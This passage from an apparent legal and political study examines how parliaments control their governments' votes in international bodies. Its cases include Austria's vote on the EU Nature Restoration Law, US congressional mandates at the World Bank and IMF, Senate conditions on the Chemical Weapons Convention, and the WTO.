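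The drawback of their reading is that a minister who dislikes an opinion can wait for a new version of the draft and declare that the old opinion has lapsed, since EU drafts change throughout the negotiations. But if opinions stayed binding after a draft changed, ministers would be held to objections that the negotiators had already met. Provinces or parliaments can reduce the problem by stating which changes would satisfy them, or by renewing their opinion shortly before the vote. The provinces had more than a year to do so after their last opinion.

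### Why the vote counted either way

The Belgian presidency accepted the vote, answering that "the minister represents her country and her vote is legally binding", according to Agence Europe. A Belgian representative told ARC2020 that the Council's legal service had confirmed this.

The chancellery said it would ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the law. Such an action does not by itself suspend a law, and the Nature Restoration Law took effect in August 2024. Quaritsch and Nigl thought the action would probably fail even if Gewessler had broken Austrian law. Article 16(2) of the Treaty on European Union says that each state's representative in the Council must be "at ministerial level" and able to commit the government and cast its vote. On the usual reading, this is a formal test, which Gewessler met as Austria's minister for the subject and its registered representative. Any instruction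 she had ignored was a matter for Austrian law.

Nehammer's side might also have argued that the presidency broke the EU's principle of sincere cooperation by ignoring the chancellor's letter. Quaritsch and Nigl reply that a general principle cannot override the clear wording of Article 16(2), and that it is hard to see what the principle would have required the presidency to do. They add that the Court would hardly want to let governments reopen votes they later regretted.

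General international law takes a similar approach to treaties. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a country without showing proof of authority. Other representatives normally need "full powers", a document authorising them, unless the states concerned evidently meant to do without it. The article does not require other governments to ask whether a parliament has agreed.

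Under Article 46, a state cannot escape a treaty by pointing to a breach of its own rules on who may conclude treaties, unless the breach was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest only if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice.

The exception is narrow. In a border dispute with Cameroon, decided by the International Court of Justice in 2002, Nigeria argued that its head of state had signed a 1975 declaration on the maritime boundary without the approval that its constitution required. The court rejected this argument. It agreed that rules on who may sign treaties are fundamentally important, but held that states have no general duty to follow constitutional developments in other countries, and that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly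 publicised it.

These articles concern a state's consent to a treaty, so they apply to a vote on an EU law only by analogy. Even if applied that way, they would not have helped Nehammer much, because Austria's own lawyers disputed the breach, so it was hardly evident to 26 other governments. His best argument would have come from Article 47 of the Convention, which lets a state rely on a specific limit to its representative's authority if it told the other states beforehand. Nehammer did write before the vote, but he could not restrict Gewessler's authority himself, and the two of them disputed whether the provinces' opinion still restricted it.

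The rule protects the other governments, which could not rely on any vote if they first had to settle questions of Austrian constitutional law. But it means that only Austria could penalize Gewessler, and she had little to fear there. Her party's voters wanted the law, an election was due on 29 September, and she could not count on a place in the next government. Nehammer could have asked the Federal President to dismiss her, but that would probably have ended the coalition a few months early. She stayed in office until a new government took office in March 2025.

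## United States: Congress's instructions to its directors at the World Bank and the IMF

The US Congress controls American votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in two ways. For a few large decisions, such as a change in either institution's charter, the government cannot agree until Congress passes a law. For loans and everyday policy, Congress writes standing instructions into statutes. One such instruction can apply to every loan of a certain kind for decades, unlike the Austrian parliament's instruction to its ministers, which covered a single trade agreement.

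The World Bank lends to poorer countries for development, and the IMF lends to countries that are running short of foreign currency. The United States has more votes than any other member in both, but far too few to decide on loans by itself.

### What the United States can block alone

Each IMF member's quota determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. The United States has 17.42 percent of the quotas and 16.49 percent of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase*. Its share of the votes is smaller because every member also gets the same number of basic votes.

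The World Bank has two main lending arms. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends mostly to middle-income countries, and the International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest. The figures for the American share of the votes in each come from the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2025).

| Institution | US share of votes | Can the US alone block a loan? | Can the US alone block a charter amendment? |
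|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | 16.49 percent | No | Yes |
| IBRD | 16.07 percent | No | Yes |
| IDA | 9.77 percent | No | No |

Amending the charter of the IMF or the IBRD requires 85 percent of the votes, so a member with more than 15 percent can block an amendment. Only the United States has a share that large. In 1989, when its share of IBRD votes had fallen below 20 percent, the members raised the majority required there from 80 to 85 percent, and the United States kept its veto.

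A loan needs only half the votes to pass. To block one at the IBRD, the United States would need other members with about 34 percent of the votes to oppose it too, and Japan, China, Germany, France and Britain together have less than that. The executive directors, who represent the members and run daily business, rarely count votes. They usually talk until nobody objects strongly enough to hold up the decision.

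### Decisions that need a law first

The Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945 authorises American membership in both institutions. Under Section 5, Congress must give authorisation by law before anyone may, on behalf of the United States, consent to a change in its IMF quota, buy more IBRD shares, accept an amendment to either charter or lend money to either institution.

Section 5 works much like the German rule on rescue loans, but it does not have to order a no vote, because the IMF cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent. An amendment also fails unless members with 85 percent of all votes accept it, and if Congress does nothing, the American votes do not count toward that 85 percent.

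Section 5 is harder to satisfy than the German rule because both chambers of Congress have to pass a law, not just a resolution, and Congress usually has to provide money as well.

### The five-year wait for the 2010 IMF reforms

In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that would double the quotas and shift more than 6 percent of them to fast-growing and underrepresented countries. The package also included a charter amendment that would require all executive directors to be elected. At the time, the five largest members appointed theirs.

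The Obama administration had helped to negotiate the package, but it could not accept the quota increase or the amendment unless Congress passed a law. The increase needed the consent of members with 70 percent of the quotas, which the other members could have reached without the United States. But the governors had made the increase depend on the amendment, which needed the acceptance of three-fifths of the members and 85 percent of the votes. The United States then had about 16.7 percent of the votes, so all the other members together could reach only about 83.3 percent.

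The IMF's governors had hoped to complete the reforms by October 2012, but the administration did not ask Congress for the necessary legislation until 2013. It proposed to pay for the larger American quota by cutting an American credit line to the IMF, so the total commitment would hardly change. Opponents, most of them Republicans, objected that the IMF could use quota money more freely than a credit line, and some disliked its large loans to Greece. In March 2014 the Senate removed the reforms from a bill on aid to Ukraine because the House would not accept them. Congress approved them in a spending law in December 2015, and they took effect on 26 January 2016.

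In return, Congress got an end to the IMF's "systemic exemption". This exemption, created in 2010, let the IMF lend Greece an unusually large sum despite doubts about whether Greece could repay, because a default might have hurt other countries. In the 2015 law, Congress pressed for the exemption to end, and the IMF's board abolished it in January 2016, days before the reforms took effect. The IMF's own staff had already proposed replacing it, so Congress was probably pressing for a change that the IMF was already somewhat open to.

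The IMF could still raise money during the delay. In 2012 other members pledged more than 450 billion dollars in temporary loans, but the United States did not take part. Loans to the IMF bring no votes, so China, whose economy had outgrown its quota, could lend more money but would not gain influence by doing so.

China also set up its own bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016. China has 26.4 percent of the votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), observers widely believe that one of China's motives was dissatisfaction with its voting share in existing institutions. Britain, Germany and France joined, although American officials had voiced concerns about how the bank would be run.

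Congress was not the only cause of this. China announced its plan in October 2013, when the reforms were only a year late, and it had other reasons to want a bank to finance roads and railways. Even after the reforms, China's share of IMF and World Bank votes fell further short of its share of the world economy than any other member's did. But the delay gave China a good argument, since the United States had agreed to a modest change in 2010 and then failed to deliver it.

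The rule is a problem only because the American share is so large. In October 2025 two members had still not consented to their own quota increases under the 2010 package, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). The reforms had taken effect without them almost ten years earlier.

### The quota increase that waited for Congress in 2026

The same thing has happened with the latest increase. On 15 December 2023 the governors approved a 50 percent rise in all quotas, worth about 320 billion dollars (IMF (2023)). Because every quota would grow by the same percentage, voting shares, including those of China and the United States, would not change.

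This time the increase itself needs the consent of members with 85 percent of the quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented. Without the United States, consent can reach at most 82.58 percent. The IMF's board has repeatedly extended the deadline, most recently in May 2026, by six months to 15 November (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026)).

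In April 2026, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva said she was optimistic about Congress (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*, 2026). She also said the IMF was not running out of money, which gave legislators little reason to hurry. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeated that the administration wanted an IMF funded mainly by quotas and added that the Fund had enough resources (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

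In June French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give the missing consent. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let the American governor at the IMF agree to raise the US quota by half, or about 41.5 billion special drawing rights (SDRs). The IMF creates SDRs as a reserve asset and also uses them as its unit of account. The consent would take effect only after Congress had provided the money in a separate appropriations act.

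Hill would also close a gap in the requirement for prior approval. When the IMF creates new SDRs, it distributes them in proportion to quotas. The Treasury may vote for this without Congress passing a law, as long as the US share in each of the IMF's five-year planning periods stays below the US quota. In August 2021 the IMF created SDRs worth 650 billion dollars. The US share was about 113 billion, below the quota of roughly 117 billion, so the Treasury only had to consult members of Congress beforehand.

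Hill's text would halve the limit, apply it to any eight-year period and lengthen the notice to Congress from 90 to 180 days. Under that rule, the 2021 vote would have required an act of Congress. The episode shows that any threshold for parliamentary approval is weak because the government helps negotiate the size of a decision and can keep it just small enough to avoid a vote at home.

### From statute to director

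Most decisions of the two boards fall outside section 5, and for these Congress relies on standing instructions. A typical instruction requires the Secretary of the Treasury to direct the American executive director to use "the voice and vote of the United States" for or against something. "Voice" covers what the director argues in the boardroom and in private. American officials call these instructions mandates, but unlike a Danish mandate, which covers one negotiation, they remain in force until they expire or Congress repeals them. Where no instruction applies, the Treasury decides what position the director takes.

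*Treasury Has Sustained Its Formal Process to Promote U.S. Policies* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 70 instructions that applied to the IMF. Each of GAO's earlier reviews since 2001 had found nearly 70. GAO distinguished "policy" mandates, which require the director to promote a goal such as workers' rights, from "directed vote" mandates, which require a vote against certain loans. One directed vote mandate covers countries that fail to comply with an American law against human trafficking.

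To keep track of so many instructions, Treasury staff compile them in a manual, which they update every year, and send the director letters about new ones. In 1999 the Treasury also set up a task force, which by 2006 met once a month. Before each meeting, its members looked at the IMF board's calendar and worked out which instructions applied to which countries. The official responsible for a country then drafted a position with the director's staff, and the director presented it to the board. Sometimes the Treasury approached IMF officials before they left to negotiate with the borrower, when a proposal was still easy to change.

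The task force also looked for the best time to make a convincing case for each mandate. This is sensible diplomacy, but it lets Treasury officials decide when to press a goal. They have much less discretion when the statute requires a no vote.

The Senate confirms the American governors and executive directors, so it is supposed to have a say in who receives the instructions. In June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, no Senate-confirmed US representative was serving at the World Bank or the IMF, and some of the posts had been without a presidential appointee for more than a decade. Treasury civil servants filled in. They are unlikely to resist the Treasury's orders, but senators have lost the chance to question nominees about how they would vote.

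### Human rights and the environment

Congress's best-known order on human rights is section 701 of the *International Financial Institutions Act* (1977). It instructs American directors to oppose assistance to any government that engages in a pattern of gross violations of internationally recognised human rights, such as torture or prolonged detention without charges. The order exempts assistance that directly serves the basic needs of the country's people. It originally covered the development banks, and Congress added the IMF in 1992.

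That wording leaves the executive to judge whether a government's abuses form a pattern and whether a project, such as a rural clinic or the road to it, serves basic needs. The Carter administration opposed loans to Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay under this section. In 1981 the Reagan administration stopped doing so, saying that the four countries' human rights records had improved. Many in Congress disagreed, but the section left that judgment to the administration.

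The Pelosi amendment of 1989 is much harder to avoid through interpretation. Nancy Pelosi, then a junior member of the House, proposed it after environmental groups had documented the damage done by dams and roads financed by the World Bank. The amendment forbids American directors at the development banks to vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless an assessment of those effects has been available for at least 120 days before the vote. The board must have the assessment, and local groups must have access to it or a summary.

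Anyone can check whether 120 days have passed, and American officials have to decide only whether others have had time to study a project, not whether the project is good. The amendment is weaker in one respect, because a director may abstain instead of voting no.

### Daugirdas's case for Congress

Many scholars think that international organisations strengthen presidents at the expense of Congress, much as Moravcsik argued about European governments and their parliaments. The law professor Kristina Daugirdas disputed this in *Congress Underestimated*, a 2013 article in the *American Journal of International Law*. Using the World Bank as her case study, she examined what Congress had ordered over several decades, whether the executive had complied and whether the Bank had then changed.

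She concluded that Congress had shaped both American policy and the Bank itself. Presidents often claimed that the Constitution did not allow Congress to bind their diplomacy, but the Treasury generally followed the instructions anyway. It had good reason to, because IDA needs new contributions every three years and Congress decides whether the United States pays.

Environmental policy strongly supports her view. The World Bank expanded its rules on environmental assessment around the time of the Pelosi amendment. The Asian Development Bank later required the publication of draft assessments 120 days before its board considers the most sensitive projects, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development set the same period for those in the public sector. Other governments also wanted better assessments, but they are unlikely to have all chosen 120 days independently.

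Congress had even more success when it made funding depend on its demands. In 1993 Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the World Bank, made it clear that funding for IDA depended on the Bank becoming more open and creating an independent body to hear complaints from people harmed by its projects. The Bank's directors created that body, the Inspection Panel, in September. People who live near a Bank-funded dam in India, for example, can now complain to the Panel directly, regardless of the American director's view of the project.

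Environmental groups had contacts near the projects and could tell Congress things that the Treasury did not know or did not mention. Such organisations were still meeting officials every month in 2015 through the Tuesday Group, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American aid agency and a non-governmental organisation co-chaired the group, and members could raise concerns about loans before the vote.

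Daugirdas's evidence is convincing about the World Bank but harder to extend to other bodies. The Bank regularly asks for money, and it finances projects that campaigners can photograph. The IMF asks for quota increases much less often, and its board discusses budget deficits and exchange rates. GAO found that the Treasury had some influence on IMF policy, but that one could rarely attribute a change to a single member because the board decides by consensus.

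### Loans that passed over American objections

Judged only by the loans they stopped, American no votes had little effect. The Carter administration voted no or abstained on roughly a hundred development bank loans on human rights grounds, and the banks approved nearly all that came to a vote. This is unsurprising, because a member with a sixth of the votes or less needs allies to block a loan, and Congress's instructions did not bind other governments.

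The Inspection Panel, a World Bank complaints body that Congress had pushed for, helped end the Bank's role in a Chinese project that the United States had voted against without success. In June 1999 the Bank's board approved a plan to help about 58,000 poor farmers move to a part of Qinghai province, in western China, where Tibetans lived. The United States and Germany voted against it. The board agreed to withhold the money until the panel had investigated, and the panel found that the Bank had broken its own rules, including those on environmental assessment. In July 2000 China withdrew its request and said that it would pay for the project itself, which meant that the panel could not protect the people affected by it.

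Lending to China as a whole is a more recent test of Congress's instructions. In December 2019 the World Bank adopted a plan to lend the country 1 to 1.5 billion dollars a year, despite American objections. In 2021 Congress ordered American representatives at the IBRD to pursue China's "graduation", meaning an end to its borrowing. Financing for China from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank fell from 4.3 billion dollars in 2020 to 2 billion in 2025. In October 2026 Bessent called the planned end of World Bank lending to China "an important milestone", according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026).

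Congress got the result it wanted on World Bank lending to China, but its instruction may have had little effect. The Bank's members had already agreed in 2018 to limit lending to countries above a certain income level, which China had passed in 2016. Both Trump administrations also wanted the lending to stop, so during those periods Congress was telling the Treasury to do what it was already doing.

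A count of votes can also understate American influence. The Congressional Research Service cites several studies suggesting that the United States has considerable informal influence and that its allies, for example, tend to get more favourable programmes. Staff who expect American opposition may change a loan or never propose it. But the Treasury and the State Department hold most of this influence and can use it for goals that Congress never set.

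### New orders and forgotten ones

Congress keeps adding instructions. Hill's amendment of June 2026 consents to the quota increase and also contains several instructions. The American representatives would have to oppose any increase in the weight of China's currency in the basket that determines the value of SDRs, unless the Treasury certified, among other things, that China had not manipulated its exchange rate in the past year. They would also have to oppose exchanging SDRs for the benefit of governments that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. At the World Bank and the other institutions, they would encourage projects that make countries less dependent on Russian grain, fertiliser and energy.

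By putting the instructions and the consent in one text, Hill could win votes for the IMF's money from members who care more about China. A text before his committee in April went further. It would have required the United States to oppose any increase in China's IMF votes, except through charter amendments that Congress had authorised by law (U.S. House of Representatives (2026)). The exception would keep the standing instruction from contradicting a later law.

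Other instructions lack such safeguards and can conflict. Since 1986 American directors have had to oppose assistance for producing any commodity for export if the world market has a surplus and the exports would substantially injure American producers. Suppose a bank proposes a loan to expand wheat exports from Kazakhstan when wheat is plentiful. Under Hill's amendment the director would encourage the loan because it reduces dependence on Russia, but the 1986 law might require a vote against it. Hill's amendment applies only "to the extent practicable" and the Treasury could waive it, so the 1986 law would probably prevail.

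Mandates often overlap. In 2006 GAO found nine on trade and seven on debt. The Treasury complained that having so many mandates could undermine its influence at the IMF. It has an obvious interest in receiving fewer orders, but the complaint is plausible, because other directors have little reason to negotiate over an American objection if they know that a statute requires it.

Some instructions remain in law after the problem they addressed has passed. Under Section 701, directors must still consider how helpful "Democratic Kampuchea", the Khmer Rouge's name for Cambodia, has been in accounting for missing American soldiers. The Khmer Rouge lost the capital in 1979. An outdated clause like this does little harm, but it suggests that nobody regularly reviews the whole list for instructions to repeal.

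Congress has also made it harder to find out whether the Treasury follows its instructions. An annual report on the international financial institutions once had to describe every loan and the progress on human rights and environmental goals. In 1998 Congress replaced these requirements with a shorter list of general topics, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The Treasury must still report progress on major policy goals in current law, but it has more freedom to choose which ones to discuss.

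In May 2026 the House voted 391 to 18 for a bill against American funding of foreign shrimp farms through these institutions. According to Congress Docket's *House Roll Call 156* (2026), the bill would also require a yearly report on whether American representatives comply with existing policies to oppose financing for certain commodities. Congress had ordered directors to vote against such loans forty years earlier.

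Newer instructions often have an expiry date. The 2021 order on China's graduation lapses after seven years, and a 2022 order on debt relief for poor countries requires an annual report and lapses after five. Hill's order on China's currency would last ten years, and the one on Russian supplies would last no more than two. Expiry dates force Congress to decide whether it still wants an instruction, but a useful one can lapse because legislators were too busy to renew it.

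## United States: Senate conditions on treaty votes and the limits of Congress's power

The US Senate can attach conditions to its consent to a treaty. In 1997 it used such a condition to control American votes on amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention, without telling the president which way to vote. Congress has had less success with other orders about international bodies. Presidents claim that the Constitution puts them in charge of diplomacy, and they can withdraw the country from a body.

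### Three ways to join an international body

Congress's control over American votes depends partly on how the United States joined.

| Route | Who must approve | Examples | What Congress can use later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | UN Charter; Chemical Weapons Convention; UN climate convention | Conditions in the Senate's resolution of consent; funding; new laws |
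| Agreement approved by statute | Majorities in both chambers | World Bank; IMF; World Trade Organization | Rules in the statute; funding; new laws |
| Agreement by the president alone | Nobody in Congress | Paris Agreement on climate change | Funding; new laws |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can stop a treaty, so a president often has to accept conditions to win the last few votes. The president may ratify only on the terms the Senate sets. The House of Representatives has no vote on a treaty, but it votes on agreements approved by statute. Congress can also use the approving statute to set lasting rules, as it did for votes at the World Bank and the IMF.

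Congress has the least control when a president joins an international agreement alone. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, classify the Paris Agreement as one of these cases. President Obama joined it, President Trump left, President Biden rejoined and Trump left again, all without a vote in Congress. The negotiators had made national emissions targets non-binding, partly so that Obama would not need the Senate's approval.

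Congress also has to learn about an agreement before it can object. The 1972 Case–Zablocki Act requires the State Department to report international agreements to Congress, and in 2022 Congress extended this requirement to important non-binding ones. In *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*, Anderson (2026) announced that the legal publication Lawfare was going to court because it thought this transparency had been lost.

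### The vote the Senate required in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its members meet in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. President Clinton wanted the United States to be a member by the time the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, and this deadline gave reluctant senators leverage.

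The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than necessary. Its resolution contained 28 conditions, which the administration and the Senate had prepared together over several months, according to Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Before the vote, senators struck out five harsher conditions, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify.

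In condition 6, the U.S. Senate (1997) required an American representative to attend every amendment conference and "cast a vote, either affirmative or negative, on all proposed amendments". If the conference adopts an amendment, the president must submit it to the Senate as a new treaty.

The condition has to be read with Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An amendment passes if a majority of all members vote for it and none votes against. It takes effect for every member 30 days after all those that voted yes have ratified it. It therefore binds members that abstained or were absent, even if they have not ratified it.

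If 120 of the convention's 193 members voted for an amendment and the other 73, including the United States, abstained, the amendment would bind all 193 once the 120 had ratified it. Without condition 6, a president who feared that the Senate would reject an amendment could have abstained and let it take effect without a Senate vote.

Under condition 6, the president can either vote no, which defeats the amendment, or vote yes, which makes the United States one of the countries that must ratify it. After a yes vote, the amendment cannot take effect anywhere until two-thirds of the senators voting have consented. Germany's ban on unapproved abstentions closes a similar gap, but the Bundestag has to decide before the vote. The Senate can decide afterwards because, under the convention, all the other members must wait for US ratification too.

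Nobody has tested the condition, since the members have never amended the convention's main text. The same condition would not give the Senate control over votes in a body whose decisions take effect at once, because an order to vote yes or no would still leave the choice to the president, and a yes vote would be final.

Several other conditions protect Congress's control of spending. The president may make certain payments under the convention only if Congress has authorised them and provided the funds. The Senate capped the yearly American contribution to the OPCW at 25 million dollars, adjusted for inflation, with an exception for some inspection costs during the first ten years. Both chambers must approve any contribution above the cap.

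The Senate saw that the United States might lose its vote if it withheld money. The convention lets a member that is behind on its payments keep voting if the reasons are beyond its control. In condition 20, senators argued that a refusal by Congress to pay was beyond the executive's control, so the country should keep its vote. Other members have little reason to accept this, because under international law Congress is part of the state that owes the money.

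One condition governs how the United States acts in another body, the Australia Group, an informal forum of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemicals. If a member asks the group to endorse the view that the convention requires countries to remove such controls, the president must block the endorsement. The group works by consensus, so one member's objection is enough to do this.

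The resolution states that all the conditions bind the president, but the Senate has no easy way to enforce them. The White House's *To the Senate of the United States* (1997) records Clinton's promise to carry them out "without prejudice" to his constitutional powers. He could therefore follow a condition while denying that the Senate had the right to impose it.

### Chemicals added without a Senate vote

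Condition 6 covers only amendments that an amendment conference adopts. The convention has a faster procedure for making technical changes and for changing its list of chemicals. That list determines what members must declare, open to inspection or, with narrow exceptions, give up.

Under this procedure, the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body elected by the members, makes a recommendation. A proposal it supports passes unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The United States can therefore delay a change by objecting but cannot be sure of stopping it. An approved change normally takes effect for every member 180 days after the OPCW's director-general announces it.

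Condition 23 gives the Senate only information and a chance to comment on additions to the list. The president must notify the Foreign Relations Committee within ten days of learning about a proposal, and later report on how it would affect American industry and national security. The president must also consult the Senate on whether to object before the Executive Council acts, but does not have to follow the Senate's advice.

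In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Later that year, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding several groups of chemicals to the list, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, no country had to ratify the changes, which were due to take effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW (2019)).

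The faster route is well justified because the list would soon be out of date if every country that voted to add a poison also had to ratify the addition. But the Senate accepted a much weaker role in the changes most likely to happen when it accepted the convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes.

### The UN Participation Act and agreements that nobody made

The UN Participation Act of 1945 leaves American votes in the UN Security Council to the president, but Congress kept control over the supply of American troops. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members were to sign agreements with the Security Council promising it specific forces. The Act lets the president negotiate such an agreement but requires Congress to approve it by law. The president could then send the promised forces at the Council's request without asking Congress again.

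Congress could therefore have debated the size and type of the American force once, in peacetime. The arrangement was a sensible compromise between parliamentary control and speed. But it depended on agreements that no country ever signed, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the forces.

In June 1950 President Truman sent American troops to Korea without asking Congress for authority, after the Security Council had recommended helping the South. He could argue that the UN Participation Act did not apply, since he was not supplying forces under an Article 43 agreement. His critics could point to a clause saying that Congress was not authorising forces beyond those agreements. But the clause only withheld authority and did not ban such deployments, and Truman claimed to be using his own powers as commander-in-chief.

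Later presidents did sometimes ask Congress to approve military action. In January 1991, six weeks after the Security Council had authorised force against Iraq, George H. W. Bush obtained a vote in Congress in favour of war, though he maintained that he did not need it. By then the United States had voted for the UN resolution and sent hundreds of thousands of troops to the Gulf, which made it much harder for Congress to refuse.

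### A vote every five years on the World Trade Organization

Congress approved American membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by a statute, the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994. Opponents feared that other countries would outvote the United States, since each member has one vote and some decisions need only a majority. Congress responded by requiring the executive branch to consult it and by giving itself a regular chance to withdraw its approval.

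The US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, must consult the responsible congressional committees before the WTO's main bodies vote on certain matters, including interpretations of the agreements, amendments and waivers of a member's obligations, according to the text on PocketLaw. The committees cannot order the Trade Representative to vote no. The same section of the law makes it a US objective that the WTO keep deciding by consensus, which protects the United States better than voting because it can block a decision by objecting.

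The WTO rarely votes, so the duty matters less than its wording suggests. It also does not cover decisions that a government blocks. From 2017 the first Trump administration refused to agree to new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. Congress did not vote on the refusal, although many of its members shared the administration's complaints about the judges.

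The Congressional Research Service's *The WTO Withdrawal Resolutions* explains that the Trade Representative must report to Congress every five years on the costs and benefits of WTO membership. Any member of Congress may then propose a joint resolution withdrawing Congress's approval of the WTO agreement, using wording set by the U.S. Code. Special rules make it harder for leaders to keep the resolution in committee. Both chambers must pass it within 90 days, not counting certain days, and the president can veto it.

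The House rejected such resolutions by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. The Senate has never voted on one. The procedure became available again in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

If Congress does nothing, the United States stays in the WTO but withholds its consent under the rules for IMF quotas. A vote on leaving the WTO also gives the Trade Representative little guidance on any particular decision, because a member of Congress who dislikes one ruling may still want to keep the lower tariffs that American exporters enjoy. The five-yearly report probably helps Congress more, because it gives critics a fixed date to ask questions.

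### Whether a treaty body's decisions are law in American courts

Congress's control over votes would matter more if courts had to enforce whatever a treaty body decided. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington gave Congress some protection by declining to enforce a treaty body's decisions.

The case concerned the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. Members had agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide, but could allow exemptions for critical uses. At a meeting in 2004, they allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes for 2005, with terms on new production and the use of existing stocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued its own rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the rule allowed more new production than the terms permitted.

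The group argued that the members' decisions had filled in details that the treaty left open, and that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to follow the treaty. The judges disagreed. They reasoned that if such decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or the members could have changed a treaty without the Senate. Either would raise serious constitutional problems. The court therefore read the decisions as political commitments that governments could enforce only through negotiation.

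A president's vote for a decision in an international body does not automatically change American law, and Congress can still refuse to pass a law to implement it. In Germany, by contrast, much EU law binds national courts directly, so the Bundestag has more reason to control the vote itself.

The ruling interpreted only one treaty and one statute, so Congress could still make a treaty body's decisions enforceable by saying so clearly, though the constitutional doubts would remain. The ruling also does not stop the executive from using its existing powers to act on such a decision. The EPA could have followed the 2004 terms strictly without asking Congress, but the court did not order it to.

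### Can Congress give the president orders about diplomacy?

From late 2004, successive spending laws barred the State Department from paying for American delegations to UN bodies chaired by countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism. In 2009 Iran chaired the board that supervises the UN's development programme and population fund. The department wanted to send officials to a meeting and asked the Justice Department whether it had to obey the ban.

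The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legislation Prohibiting Spending for Delegations to U.N. Agencies*, dated 1 June 2009, concluded that Congress could not dictate "the modes and means" of the president's diplomacy. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, reasoned that the president represents the country abroad and chooses who does so on his behalf. In its view, Congress could refuse money for a purpose altogether, but it could not use a spending condition to give an order that the Constitution did not allow it to give directly.

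President George W. Bush had avoided the question by calling the ban advisory. The office rejected that reading because the wording was plainly mandatory, but the ban had no more effect under the office's own reading. The Obama administration sent officials to the board's meetings, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *OLC Opinion in the News*.

Much of the opinion rests on objections that earlier presidents and their lawyers had made. One concerned a 1913 law that forbids the executive to accept an invitation to any international conference without Congress's authority. President Wilson reportedly called the law "utterly futile", and his successors ignored it, but Congress never repealed it. A critic could say that the executive was citing its own past violations as evidence that they were justified.

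The office did accept some limits on the president. The Senate can refuse its consent to a treaty, and Congress can restrict a treaty's effects by passing a later law. The office left open whether Congress also has some power to withdraw the country from an organisation, at least one that deals with a subject within Congress's powers, such as foreign trade.

On 24 June, Obama signed a spending law that provided money for the IMF. It also directed the administration to press for certain policies at the World Bank and the IMF, including stronger labour and environmental standards. In his signing statement, a comment a president may issue when signing a law, he said some provisions interfered with his power over foreign relations by prescribing positions in negotiations or requiring him to consult Congress beforehand. He said he would not treat them as limiting his diplomacy.

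If Obama was right, Congress's standing instructions on how to vote at the World Bank and the IMF were only advice. The House objected, voting 429 to 2 in July for a spending amendment meant to make the administration follow the provisions. Four senior Democrats, including Barney Frank and David Obey, wrote to Obama that they had criticised Bush for choosing which laws to follow and were dismayed to see him do the same. They warned that Congress might stop funding the two institutions.

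The warning was probably more useful than a lawsuit, because the administration would have to ask Congress for money again. Congress also has a better legal argument here than in the dispute over UN delegations. American directors sit on these boards under a statute, and their votes commit money that Congress has provided, so an order to oppose a loan is closer to a spending rule than to a choice of diplomats.

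The Supreme Court ruled on a related conflict in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* in 2015. A 2002 law let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth in their passports. The State Department refused because American policy was not to recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The parents of Menachem Zivotofsky, who was born in Jerusalem, sued.

The Court ruled six to three that only the president may decide whether to recognise a foreign state and its territory, and that Congress could not make him contradict that decision in an official document. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, wrote that the Court had never let a president defy an act of Congress in foreign affairs.

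But the majority did not accept the government's broader claim that the president has exclusive power over diplomatic relations in general. The government had relied on a 1936 decision that the Office of Legal Counsel had also cited. The majority said that this decision did not free the president from Congress's lawmaking power, and it limited its own ruling to recognition. A law that ordered the United States to vote for admitting a state that the president did not recognise would now be in serious doubt. The ruling gives much less support to a president who wants to ignore Congress's instruction on how to vote on a World Bank loan.

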